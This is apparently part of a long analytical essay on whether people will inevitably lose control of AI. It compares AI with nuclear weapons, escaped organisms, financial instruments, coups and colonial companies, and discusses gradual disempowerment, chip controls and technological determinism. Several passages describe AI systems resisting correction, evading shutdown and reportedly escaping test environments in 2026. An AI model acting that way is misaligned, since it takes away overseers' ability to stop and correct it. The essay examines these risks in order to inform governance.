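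The British state had an advantage that Velázquez lacked, because the Company depended on the state for its charter, naval support and, from 1772, money. Parliament imposed some supervision in 1773 and a government board in 1784. It ended the Company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over the Company's territories in 1858, after a large part of the Company's Indian army had mutinied. The move from first supervision to direct rule took 85 years. Both the Company and the Crown ruled the people of Bengal without their consent, so the transfer did not give them back any control.

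### How often do armies and companies obey?

Historians remember these agents because they took power. Their cases show that betrayal is possible, but to estimate how often it happens, we also need to count the agents who obeyed. The East India Company had three armies in 1857. Most of the regular infantry regiments in the Bengal army mutinied or were disarmed, but the Bombay army had only a few mutinies and the Madras army stayed almost entirely loyal. The Company was also unusual among English trading companies. The Muscovy Company and the Levant Company traded for centuries without conquering anybody, and the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its vast territory in 1870 for £300,000 and some land.

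Better figures exist for modern armies. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. If there were about 150 independent countries on average during that period, a government's chance of falling to a coup was about 2.5% a year. Not all coups came from the army, so the rate for armies alone was somewhat lower.

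A constant risk of 2.5% a year would give a 72% chance of at least one successful coup in 50 years. But the risk was very uneven. Some countries had several coups, while Britain, Canada and the United States had none, although their soldiers had more than enough weapons to remove a government. This supports Armstrong's argument that agents behave well largely because strong institutions restrain them. It also counts against the idea that a stronger agent always takes over. However, a coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or warn the government. A thousand copies of one AI model might be less likely to disagree with one another.

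### Two routes to losing control

The mamluks took power by killing a sultan. Other rulers gradually became figureheads as ministers and parliaments made more of the decisions. People could lose control of AI in the same two ways. A system might resist correction, or people might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. *Who Can Say No?* describes the second way as the real problem: "control is not taken; it is given away".

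The two routes to losing control need different precautions. If an AI resists, its developer's stop command fails, which a test might reveal in advance. If people have come to depend on the AI, the command would work, but stopping the system would be too disruptive for anyone to do it, as has happened with older technologies. A system could pass every shutdown test in the laboratory and still contribute to this second kind of loss.

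Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues named the second route *gradual disempowerment* in 2025. They argue that it could happen even if no AI seeks power or coordinates with others. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives people influence even between elections. If AI does most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from a few AI companies and rely on automated police. People could still vote, but the government would have less reason to care what they wanted. The changes could also reinforce each other. Companies that profited from AI could pay for lobbying and media campaigns, which would weaken the demand for rules, and a country that slowed down would fear falling behind.

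*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls the paper an excellent attempt at the problem but identifies no good solution. Chin and colleagues summarise Adam Bales's distinction between forms of disempowerment, which helps to show what people would lose. AI systems might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised while remaining rich and comfortable.

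Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following individual countries over much longer periods. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. The mechanism is plausible, but strong institutions may prevent it from working. Oil is also only a mild version of the problem, because oil states still need human soldiers.

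*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that many such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence. An economic crisis, a war or a public backlash might stop the process early. But people would regain influence only if they used the interruption to take decisions back from AI.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with regents and armies. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming rivals to humanity. Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that both optimists and pessimists tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

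*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, developing it into products, and people adopting those products. In slides on the same work, Narayanan stresses that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product based on it will be useful. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, the paper predicts that adoption will lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators move slowly. Companies would have to see a system work reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Meanwhile, people could keep control with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. Aalborg University summarises the paper's position as saying that existing institutions are sufficient.

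Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They distinguish intelligence from power, and point out that people owe their power largely to tools and institutions, so people who use AI would become more powerful as well. If this is right, Aguirre is wrong to imagine unaided humans facing a far superior opponent. But his argument doesn't depend on an AI being better at everything. An AI much better than people at breaking into computers and hiding what it had done could still be hard to control.

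*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their view can seem almost tautological, but say they need to state it because the superintelligence view contradicts it.

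The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is a good answer to gradual disempowerment, which can't go far until governments and businesses have handed over a great deal of work. Slow adoption gives less protection against an AI that resists correction, because AI developers use their own models almost immediately, even though hospitals and courts may take 20 years to trust a new system. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a research test at OpenAI, and the agents reached the internet though no regulator or customer had adopted them.

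## How well do the analogies fit AI?

People compare AI with regents, electricity, bombs and viruses, and each comparison leads to a different prediction. People who make these predictions are arguing from analogy, inferring that two things alike in some known ways are probably alike in another. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used an analogy with Earth to argue that other planets might have inhabitants. Like Earth, they orbit the sun and get their light from it, some turn on their axes, and some have moons. These similarities are real, but the argument is weak because it leaves out the air and liquid water that life on Earth depends on.

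The philosopher Mary Hesse set out the general rule for judging analogies in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). The two cases must share features that helped cause the outcome in the familiar case, and differences matter only if they affect the outcome too. Szilard failed to keep fission secret in 1939 because a laboratory in Paris could publish on its own. The analogy would be much weaker if AI researchers needed permission to publish, but it isn't weakened by the fact that fission involves neutrons and AI doesn't.

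### Five technologies compared

The features in this table all affected whether somebody kept control in the earlier cases, or might do so with AI.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Escaped organisms | Financial instruments | Software | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None, beyond food or hosts | None | None | Advanced chips, far more for training than for running |
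| Cost of copying | Very high | None: they breed | Low | Almost none | Almost none for weights, very high for training from scratch |
| Holders | Nine states | Nobody, after an escape | Many banks and funds | Anyone | A few companies, and anyone for open models |
| Visibility of use | High | Low until something falls ill or dies | Trades visible, total risk often hidden | Low | Large data centres visible, their work hidden |
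| Self-reproduction | No | Yes | No | Only worms and viruses | Possible if an agent can reach suitable computers |
| Speed | Years to build, minutes to strike | Days to years | Less than a second to years | Seconds | Seconds to hours for an agent |
| Acts for itself | No | Yes, without plans | Only by fixed rules | Only by fixed rules | Yes, and changes its plans |
| Can people undo the harm? | No | Seldom | Often, with enough money | Usually, except for leaked secrets | Sometimes, but nobody can recall published weights |

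AI is software, so software is the closest analogy. But unlike AI, none of the technologies in these analogies makes plans, so the analogies are not good evidence about an AI that resists correction.

### Can chips play the part of uranium?

The main reason few countries have the bomb is that fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium inside it, is so hard to make. The nuclear analogy therefore depends heavily on whether AI has an equivalent. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mostly criticise the analogy but accept the comparison with fissile material. Training a leading model requires many advanced chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Only a few companies can make such chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier,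 ASML.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) mentions both companies but concludes that AI has no real counterpart to fissile material. Smugglers have reportedly taken many Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Better methods also let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

Better methods may be the most serious of these problems. Physics sets a minimum for the plutonium in a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated eight kilograms as enough for one. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI. Between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3, the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If that pace continued, a company that a treaty limited to 10,000 chips could, after three years, do what once took about 220,000. The limit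 would still keep the company behind rivals with the same methods and more chips, but it would not keep any particular ability out of reach for long.

Hatz reports two more weaknesses, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a study that favours controls on chips. Chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. The spread of trained weights also has no nuclear parallel. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips for two months, but its 671 billion weights, at one byte each, fit in the memory of four 192-gigabyte chips. A government may be able to stop somebody from getting 2,000 chips but will struggle to stop them from getting four, although four would not be enough to serve millions of customers.

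Some researchers are more hopeful about inspection. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz includes in her review, thinks an AI treaty could become no harder to verify than nuclear ones if inspections focused on chips and engineers developed the methods beforehand. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) also recommends preparing the technical work while an agreement still looks politically unlikely. Panda warns against planning for the worst case, because no inspection system can catch every cheat and a government that insists on a perfect one will never sign an agreement.

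### The case against the nuclear analogy

In September 2026 the journal Foreign Affairs published an essay against using nuclear governance as a template for AI. The Russian version that Minval carried argues that states built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build AI faster than states can regulate it. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two.

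Daalder, who wants governments to own the most powerful AI, could answer that private ownership is a policy that governments can change. Vermeer notes that the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a public commission ownership of all fissionable material. But Congress was deciding who would run factories that the government had already paid for. It would have a much harder time taking data centres from shareholders. Because AI is privately owned, governments are less likely to take it over as completely as they took over the bomb, but it remains possible.

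Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, and AI has none. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know what to look for. But an AI model that helps chemists discover drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This difference is real, though they overstate how clear the nuclear line is. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, which is why governments argued for so long about Iran's. Hatz cites a proposal by Hickey to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. That would help inspectors, but the most useful models are valuable because they can do many different things.

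AI Frontiers adds that even one crude nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees, and a model that was impressive two years ago changes very little. Without a clear threshold like having a bomb, it is harder to decide what a non-proliferation treaty for AI would prohibit. Losing exclusive possession is also less alarming, because a developer whose old model leaks may still have a much better one. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence could change this by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage.

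The essay in Foreign Affairs also questions whether nuclear governance worked as well as its admirers think. Sweden and Switzerland gave up on the bomb because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after they became democracies. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Determined countries such as India and Pakistan got the bomb anyway. The essay attributes the avoidance of nuclear war partly to luck, and the history of near-misses supports that view.

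If cost and foreign pressure did more than treaties to limit the number of nuclear powers, they might also limit AI without a treaty. Cost would do so only while leading models remain expensive to train. Bombing a data centre would work less well than bombing Iraq's reactor did, because a copy of the model's weights may survive on a disk in another country.

According to the essay, AI also hasn't had an event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The incidents of 2026, in which models got out of their test environments, seem remote to most people and have not done large-scale harm. Yet Hiroshima didn't produce an agreement on control. The Baruch Plan failed within 18 months, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without a disaster to prompt them. A catastrophe therefore seems neither sufficient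 for restraint nor always necessary.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts the nuclear analogy in one respect: it rightly draws attention to how much responsibility rests on individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can each decide alone to release models that might eventually harm millions. But a launch kills directly, while a released model does harm later, when somebody misuses it. That delay can give a developer time to withdraw a hosted model, whereas a president cannot recall a missile after launching it.

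Gibbons also believes that nuclear analogies are leading to bad policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get advanced AI first, and the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty to argue for restraint. Since people can use the same history to argue for either racing or stopping, the choice has to rest on facts about AI. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model for a race, because the German programme its scientists feared had fallen far behind.

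*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It warns that the comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a closer match.

### Would Cold War deterrence work for AI?

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth thinks Cold War ideas are useful even where AI differs from nuclear weapons. One of them is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two rivals would both be better off holding back, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. If they expect to meet repeatedly, holding back can become the sensible choice, because each can punish the other for cheating.

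Suppose each side gets 3 in every round when both hold back and 1 when both race, and a side that races alone gets *T* in that round. After any cheating, both race from then on. Holding back is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least

(*T* − 3) ÷ (*T* − 1)

That chance must be at least 50% if *T* is 5, and at least 89% if *T* is 20. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes this thinks *T* is enormous and doubts that there will be another round, so the stability of the Cold War is a poor guide to what that leader will do. Kluth similarly thinks the AI race is closer to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and can both die in a crash that neither wants.

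The actual payoffs are unknown, and leaders may change their minds about them. Under the formula, cooperation becomes easier if a lead is worth less, for instance because rivals can catch up within months.

### Analogies that work because the cases differ

Hatz sorted the 43 works in her review by the problem they address. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, while others cover international security, international institutions, or safety rules within one country. She found that much of this work doesn't depend on AI and nuclear technology being closely alike.

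Researchers have adapted some nuclear concepts to AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power refrains from a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. But most studies of a possible international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, conclude that a direct copy would fail, partly because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz considers it useful in itself to learn that a successful policy won't transfer. Governments also once seriously discussed giving the bomb to an international authority, so people can propose equally radical plans for AI without seeming naive.

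This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to base predictions on it. A researcher can get an excellent idea from a case that differs from AI in every important way. The claim that developers will inevitably lose control is a prediction, so history supports it only if the same causes apply to AI. Hatz also repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that nuclear history is a single case.

The nuclear case gives mixed support to the claim that loss of control is inevitable, judging by whether the same causes apply to AI. It supports the prediction that a developer will lose exclusive possession to a determined rival, because spying and independent research also work against AI companies. It weakens the prediction that everyone will then have the technology, but only while chips remain scarce. The scientists lost their authority to governments, which supports the claim that developers will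 lose control but weakens the claim that people in general will. The absence of accidental nuclear explosions is only slight evidence against an inevitable loss of operational control, because a bomb can't look for ways around its locks, as an AI might. The arms race supports the claim that control over the technology's effects will be lost, since few people wanted the arsenals that resulted.

### A virus that needs a data centre

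The biological analogy fits published weights well in one respect, because in both cases a single release was enough to end the originator's control. Kerr could not recall his bees from the Brazilian forest, and Meta could not get back its LLaMA files once people had copied them. This supports the claim that developers will inevitably lose exclusive possession and authority over use, but only after a release, which they may be able to prevent.

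Copies of a model spread less easily than bees because each one needs a suitable computer. A model the size of V3 needs several advanced chips, and most of those are in data centres whose owners pay for the electricity and want to know what is using it. A smaller model can run on a home computer but is less capable. The owner of an infected computer can also switch it off and wipe it, which has no equivalent for an infected patient. Copied weights stay the same until somebody retrains them, whereas the escaped bees interbred and their descendants adapted.

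These differences weaken the case that losing operational control is inevitable, but less than they seem to. The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in 2008, after Microsoft had released a fix, and still reached millions of them. Years later it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines. Their owners could have removed it at any time, but many didn't know it was there. The ability to shut down an AI agent likewise helps only if the person who has it sees a reason to use it. Some owners might also want to keep a rogue agent running if it made them money, much as farmers in New Zealand helped spread the rabbit virus.

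Biology supports the prediction that a released technology will have consequences nobody planned. But the eradication of the cats on Marion Island weakens the claim that such consequences are always permanent.

### Markets have somebody who can halt them

The finance analogy passes Hesse's test best on exclusive possession. Competitors copied portfolio insurance and credit derivatives because they could see what the products did and expected to make money from them. The same causes operate in AI, where open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. This strongly supports the claim that developers will lose exclusive possession of any particular ability, even if nobody steals anything. It also supports the claim that they will lose authority, because J.P. Morgan could set rules for its own clients but not for Citigroup's.

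Portfolio insurance became dangerous when many funds followed the same rule, and something similar could happen if many organisations relied on the same AI model. Suppose 100 banks each use a separate system with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one fails per day, and the chance that half fail together is negligible. If they all use the same model, there is a 1% chance each day that they all fail at once. The developer might fully control how the model operates and still lose control over its effects.

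Exchanges can halt trading, which is the reassuring part of the financial analogy. A halt works because all trades pass through a few exchanges, and because it stops every trader at once, so nobody gains by ignoring it. But an AI company that pauses on its own gives its rivals time to catch up.

No authority can halt AI the way an exchange can halt trading, because an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline can't stop people from running published weights. A halt would also do more harm as people came to depend on AI. Investors can wait 15 minutes to sell their shares, but a hospital may not be able to go that long without a system that monitors its patients. When a trading halt wasn't enough, central banks could lend money, but lending would not help against a stolen weapon design.

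The financial cases weaken the claim that developers will inevitably lose control of hosted AI models, which somebody can stop, but they do little to weaken it for open models. Knight Capital's engineers regained operational control of their trading program after 45 minutes, but the program did nothing to keep itself running.

### When each model of governance might work

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by asking whether each is dangerous, has both civilian and military uses, is expensive to develop, and depends on physical things that people can control. He then says which kind of AI each model of governance would suit, rather than choosing a single best analogy.

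International governance like that for nuclear technology might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Vermeer adds that governments would also have to agree that the risks are that serious. In 2024, he thought scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour that had made the danger of nuclear war so convincing.

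If AI poses little risk, he thinks governments could follow the example of the internet. The American government paid for much of the early research, privatised the main network in 1995 and left the technical standards to private organisations. This encouraged innovation, but the government lost some authority. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of those standards, once refused an American request to change them so that officials could lawfully intercept messages.

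For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer prefers the approach used for genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules. He cites encryption as an example of what to avoid, and advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends on controlling the distribution of model weights.

Vermeer also doubted that a moratorium on AI research would work without agreement about the risks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but he noted that even many of its signatories ignored it. He thought a frightening incident might change this. The pauses of 2026 partly support his view, since most of them followed incidents, but no common rule required them.

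*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This fits Vermeer's conditions, because a government can license its own developers without waiting for other countries to agree about the danger.

Vermeer treats his scenarios as alternatives, but by 2026 AI fitted more than one of them. Training a leading model takes enormous resources and thousands of chips, which suits the nuclear approach. Running an open model takes neither, so his warning about encryption applies. Open models match the abilities of leading models within months, so the approach that suits a given ability also changes.

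## Does history show that loss of control is inevitable?

The nuclear, biological, financial and software cases show how innovators lose control, but a collection of cases can't show how often it happens. Economists have come closest to answering that question for the loss of exclusive possession. They have measured how soon competitors learn about a new product and copy it, and how much of its value the innovator keeps.

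### How soon competitors catch up

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets reached rivals. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and within about a year they knew in detail how a new product or process worked. A firm that takes three years to develop a product may therefore have competitors working on the same thing before it goes on sale.

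Learning how a product works is easier than making it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes an earlier study in which he and his colleagues chose 48 new products more or less at random from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. But one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because the innovator had practical know-how that wasn't in its patents.

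Patents gave limited protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, or by about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition a competitor can often work out cheaply. The other 40% of products had no imitator after four years, so losing exclusive possession that soon was likely but not inevitable.

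*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) covered a longer period and measured how long 46 major new products were on sale in the United States before competitors entered the market. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute this largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to growing markets. Minor products may have gone longer without competitors, since fewer firms would have wanted to copy them.

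*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to follow ideas from one firm to another. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific ideas and 4.8 years for technology. Both are longer than the lag Mansfield found in 1985, presumably because a firm has to hear about an idea, use it and publish something before it can cite the source.

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He inferred this from productivity and profits across the economy, without following individual products. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. His figure measures how the financial value was divided, not who possessed the technology. A company can keep a design completely secret and still give its customers most of the benefit.

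Open AI models trail the best closed ones by months, so AI developers have much shorter leads than the average innovator in these studies. The comparison is rough because a rival can match a model's test scores without taking its customers. None of the figures measures operational control.

### Why lists of disasters mislead

For the other kinds of control, people usually argue from lists of examples, as Suleyman does. A list can make a rare event look common. Suppose 1,000 companies launch dangerous machines and 50 lose operational control. Historians write about 30 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 950, because machines that work properly are less interesting to write about. Someone who reads all 40 accounts will find that 75% of the companies in them lost control, although the true rate is 5%.

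For exclusive possession, lists can err in the other direction, because companies don't notice or disclose every theft.

Whether an innovator seems to have kept control also depends on when one judges. James Watt distrusted the boilers of his day and used his steam engine patent to prevent others from building high-pressure engines. Soon after the patent expired in 1800, engineers built such engines, and some of the boilers exploded. Historians dispute how much Watt's caution delayed high-pressure engines. If it did delay them, an observer would have said in 1795 that Watt had kept control of his invention and in 1805 that he had lost it.

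Lists also mix different kinds of control. Suppose an innovator has a 30% chance of losing each of the four kinds, and the losses are independent. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Anyone who counts the loss of any one kind as losing control will conclude that innovators usually lose control, even though they usually keep each kind. One loss often leads to another, so the losses would be concentrated among fewer innovators and the real figure would be lower than 76%.

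A fairer test would pick one kind of control, choose the innovators before knowing what happened to them, and follow them all for the same length of time. Mansfield's study of 48 products came fairly close to this for imitation. Studying operational control this way would be much harder, since companies have little reason to publish their near-misses.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

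AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists cases of the opposite kind in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. In each one, somebody seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology but didn't. The group is most interested in cases where people hold back because of harm that would fall on others, which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* calls *resisted technological temptations*. Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*).

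Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the experiments needed to develop it. But the benefit would be spread across the whole world, so any one company or government would have an incentive to pursue it that is much smaller than its total value. The restraint is also fragile. In 2022 a small American company, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone, and the Mexican government then announced a ban.

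Some countries have given up nuclear power, and AI Impacts estimates the resulting losses at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. This shows that a rich country can abandon a useful technology for decades, but not that the whole world can, because France and China continued to run reactors, and Italy and Germany could get their electricity in other ways.

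In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that not running such trials for COVID-19 led to 100,000 to a million deaths and trillions of dollars in losses. It attributes the decision to the incentives of the ethics boards that must approve medical research, since people will blame a board if a volunteer dies, but seldom if thousands of strangers die while waiting for a vaccine. The estimate assumes that the trials would have made vaccines available much sooner, but availability also depended on how fast factories could produce them. The trials were delayed rather than permanently refused. British researchers gave the virus to 36 volunteers in 2021, when vaccines were already in use.

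AI Impacts also lists cases that it considers plausible but hasn't investigated, and some look weak. One is the use of nuclear explosions in construction. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes before stopping in 1988, so it gave up the technology only after trying it thoroughly. Another is the airship, which airlines abandoned largely because aeroplanes became better.

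The three investigated cases refute the claim that people always pursue a technology when the incentive is large. They can't show how common restraint is, because AI Impacts chose them for their outcome, just as other authors choose cases that ended in disaster. They are also weak evidence on whether innovators keep control of what they build, since in each case somebody stopped or delayed the work. The restraint came mostly from voters, campaigners and ethics boards rather than from the people who stood to profit.

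### Is the future of AI already written?

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and say that barriers can delay it but not stop it. They conclude that AI will inevitably replace human workers, and that people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to bring it about.

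Part of their evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran the first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

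Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a single inventor can't prevent a technology by keeping quiet, as Szilard found in 1939, but much weaker evidence that everyone acting together couldn't. Hall and Héroult, for example, both wanted cheap aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been isolated from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet, like the Spanish, they had irrigation, cities with street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies sooner or later find it.

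In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago thinks this is wrong, because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. The Maya built a raised road more than 60 miles long but didn't use wheeled vehicles on it. He adds that Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

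These examples seriously weaken the claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order and soon after they become possible. They weaken the claim that technologies arrive eventually less, since wheeled transport is now common in Mexico. But the Spanish introduced it, so its adoption there doesn't show that Mexicans would have invented it themselves. A delay of several centuries would also matter a great deal to the people who lived through it.

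The argument from economic and military pressure is more persuasive. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries can do without nuclear power, because coal and gas are available. They think a better test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They also accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

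Drago points out that this is narrower than their opening claim about the whole of civilisation. He also calls it unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, a determinist can say that its advantages weren't overwhelming after all. This is a fair criticism unless determinists say in advance which technologies they mean. Barnett and colleagues do name AI, so events could prove them wrong. Their example of nuclear weapons only partly supports them, because although somebody did build the bomb, dozens of countries that could have built one chose not to.

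Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy. Solar and wind power were once too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and investors paid for them until they became cheap. The subsidies helped lower prices, although a determinist could argue that economic pressure still decided the outcome, since people bought solar panels once they cost less. Companies and governments might similarly develop AI that assists workers before AI that replaces them, but developing it first won't help if replacing workers turns out to be far cheaper.

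Even some determinists think choices matter. *Water Above the Ocean* holds that the way a society produces goods largely explains what kind of society it is. But it also notes that although water runs downhill, plenty of it never reaches the lowest valley, and some stays frozen in glaciers for a million years. The essay compares how British colonies became independent. Independence was probably coming to all of them, but Canada and Australia got it slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

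*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* argues that determinists ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. A more coordinated civilisation could choose which technologies to develop. Governments did something like this when they phased out CFCs, though good substitutes made it easier.

Both sides of this debate have commercial interests. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago runs his own company and wants talented people to build tools that keep workers employed. Drago thinks the job advertisement undermines the essay's argument, because nobody would need to work to bring about something inevitable. That objection is weak, because an oil company can be sure that somebody will drill a field and still want to drill it first.

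### Would inevitable invention mean inevitable loss?

If Barnett and colleagues are right that somebody will inevitably build AI that can do every job, no developer could keep that ability to itself for long, because others would discover it independently. Developers would also lose some control over its use, because if one company refused to replace workers, a competitor would do so.

That would not mean the AI would disobey. Barnett and colleagues do not claim it would, and the medical cures and material wealth they hope for depend on machines doing useful work for people. Commercial pressure can even favour operational control. In the 1850s Elisha Otis sold lifts with a brake that gripped automatically if the rope broke, and the brake was a reason to buy one. Similarly, few people would buy a cleaning robot that did not stop on command.

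This pressure works best when customers can see a fault and suffer from it themselves, and badly when failures are rare or affect other people, as when StarLink maize got into food. Competition can also lead a company to skip tests that its customers never see. Economic determinism therefore gives reasons to expect both better stop buttons and less careful testing.

*Water Above the Ocean* warns of something closer to gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. The developers, or the officials who commanded the AI, would have more control than before, and everyone else would have less. Whether this happens depends on how people distribute power after AI is invented, and determinism about inventions doesn't settle that.

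### The mathematics of "sooner or later"

Another argument for inevitability relies on almost no history. Martin Hellman, who helped invent public-key cryptography, has argued since the 1980s that nuclear deterrence resembles Russian roulette. Even if each pull is very unlikely to fire the gun, a player who never stops will eventually die. By the same reasoning, if people have some chance of losing control of AI every year, they will lose it sooner or later.

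Whether they will depends on how the yearly chance changes. The *hazard rate*, *h*(*t*), is the chance per year of losing control at time *t*, given that nobody has lost it before then. The chance of keeping control until time *T* is

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral adds up the hazard over all the years until *T*. If the total grows without limit, the chance of keeping control falls toward zero, but if it levels off, some chance remains forever. The table compares four hazards that all start at 2% a year.

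| Years | Stays at 2% | Halves every ten years | Falls as 2% ÷ (1 + *t*/10) | Doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 87% | 87% | 75% |
| 50 | 37% | 76% | 70% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 14% | 75% | 62% | 0% |
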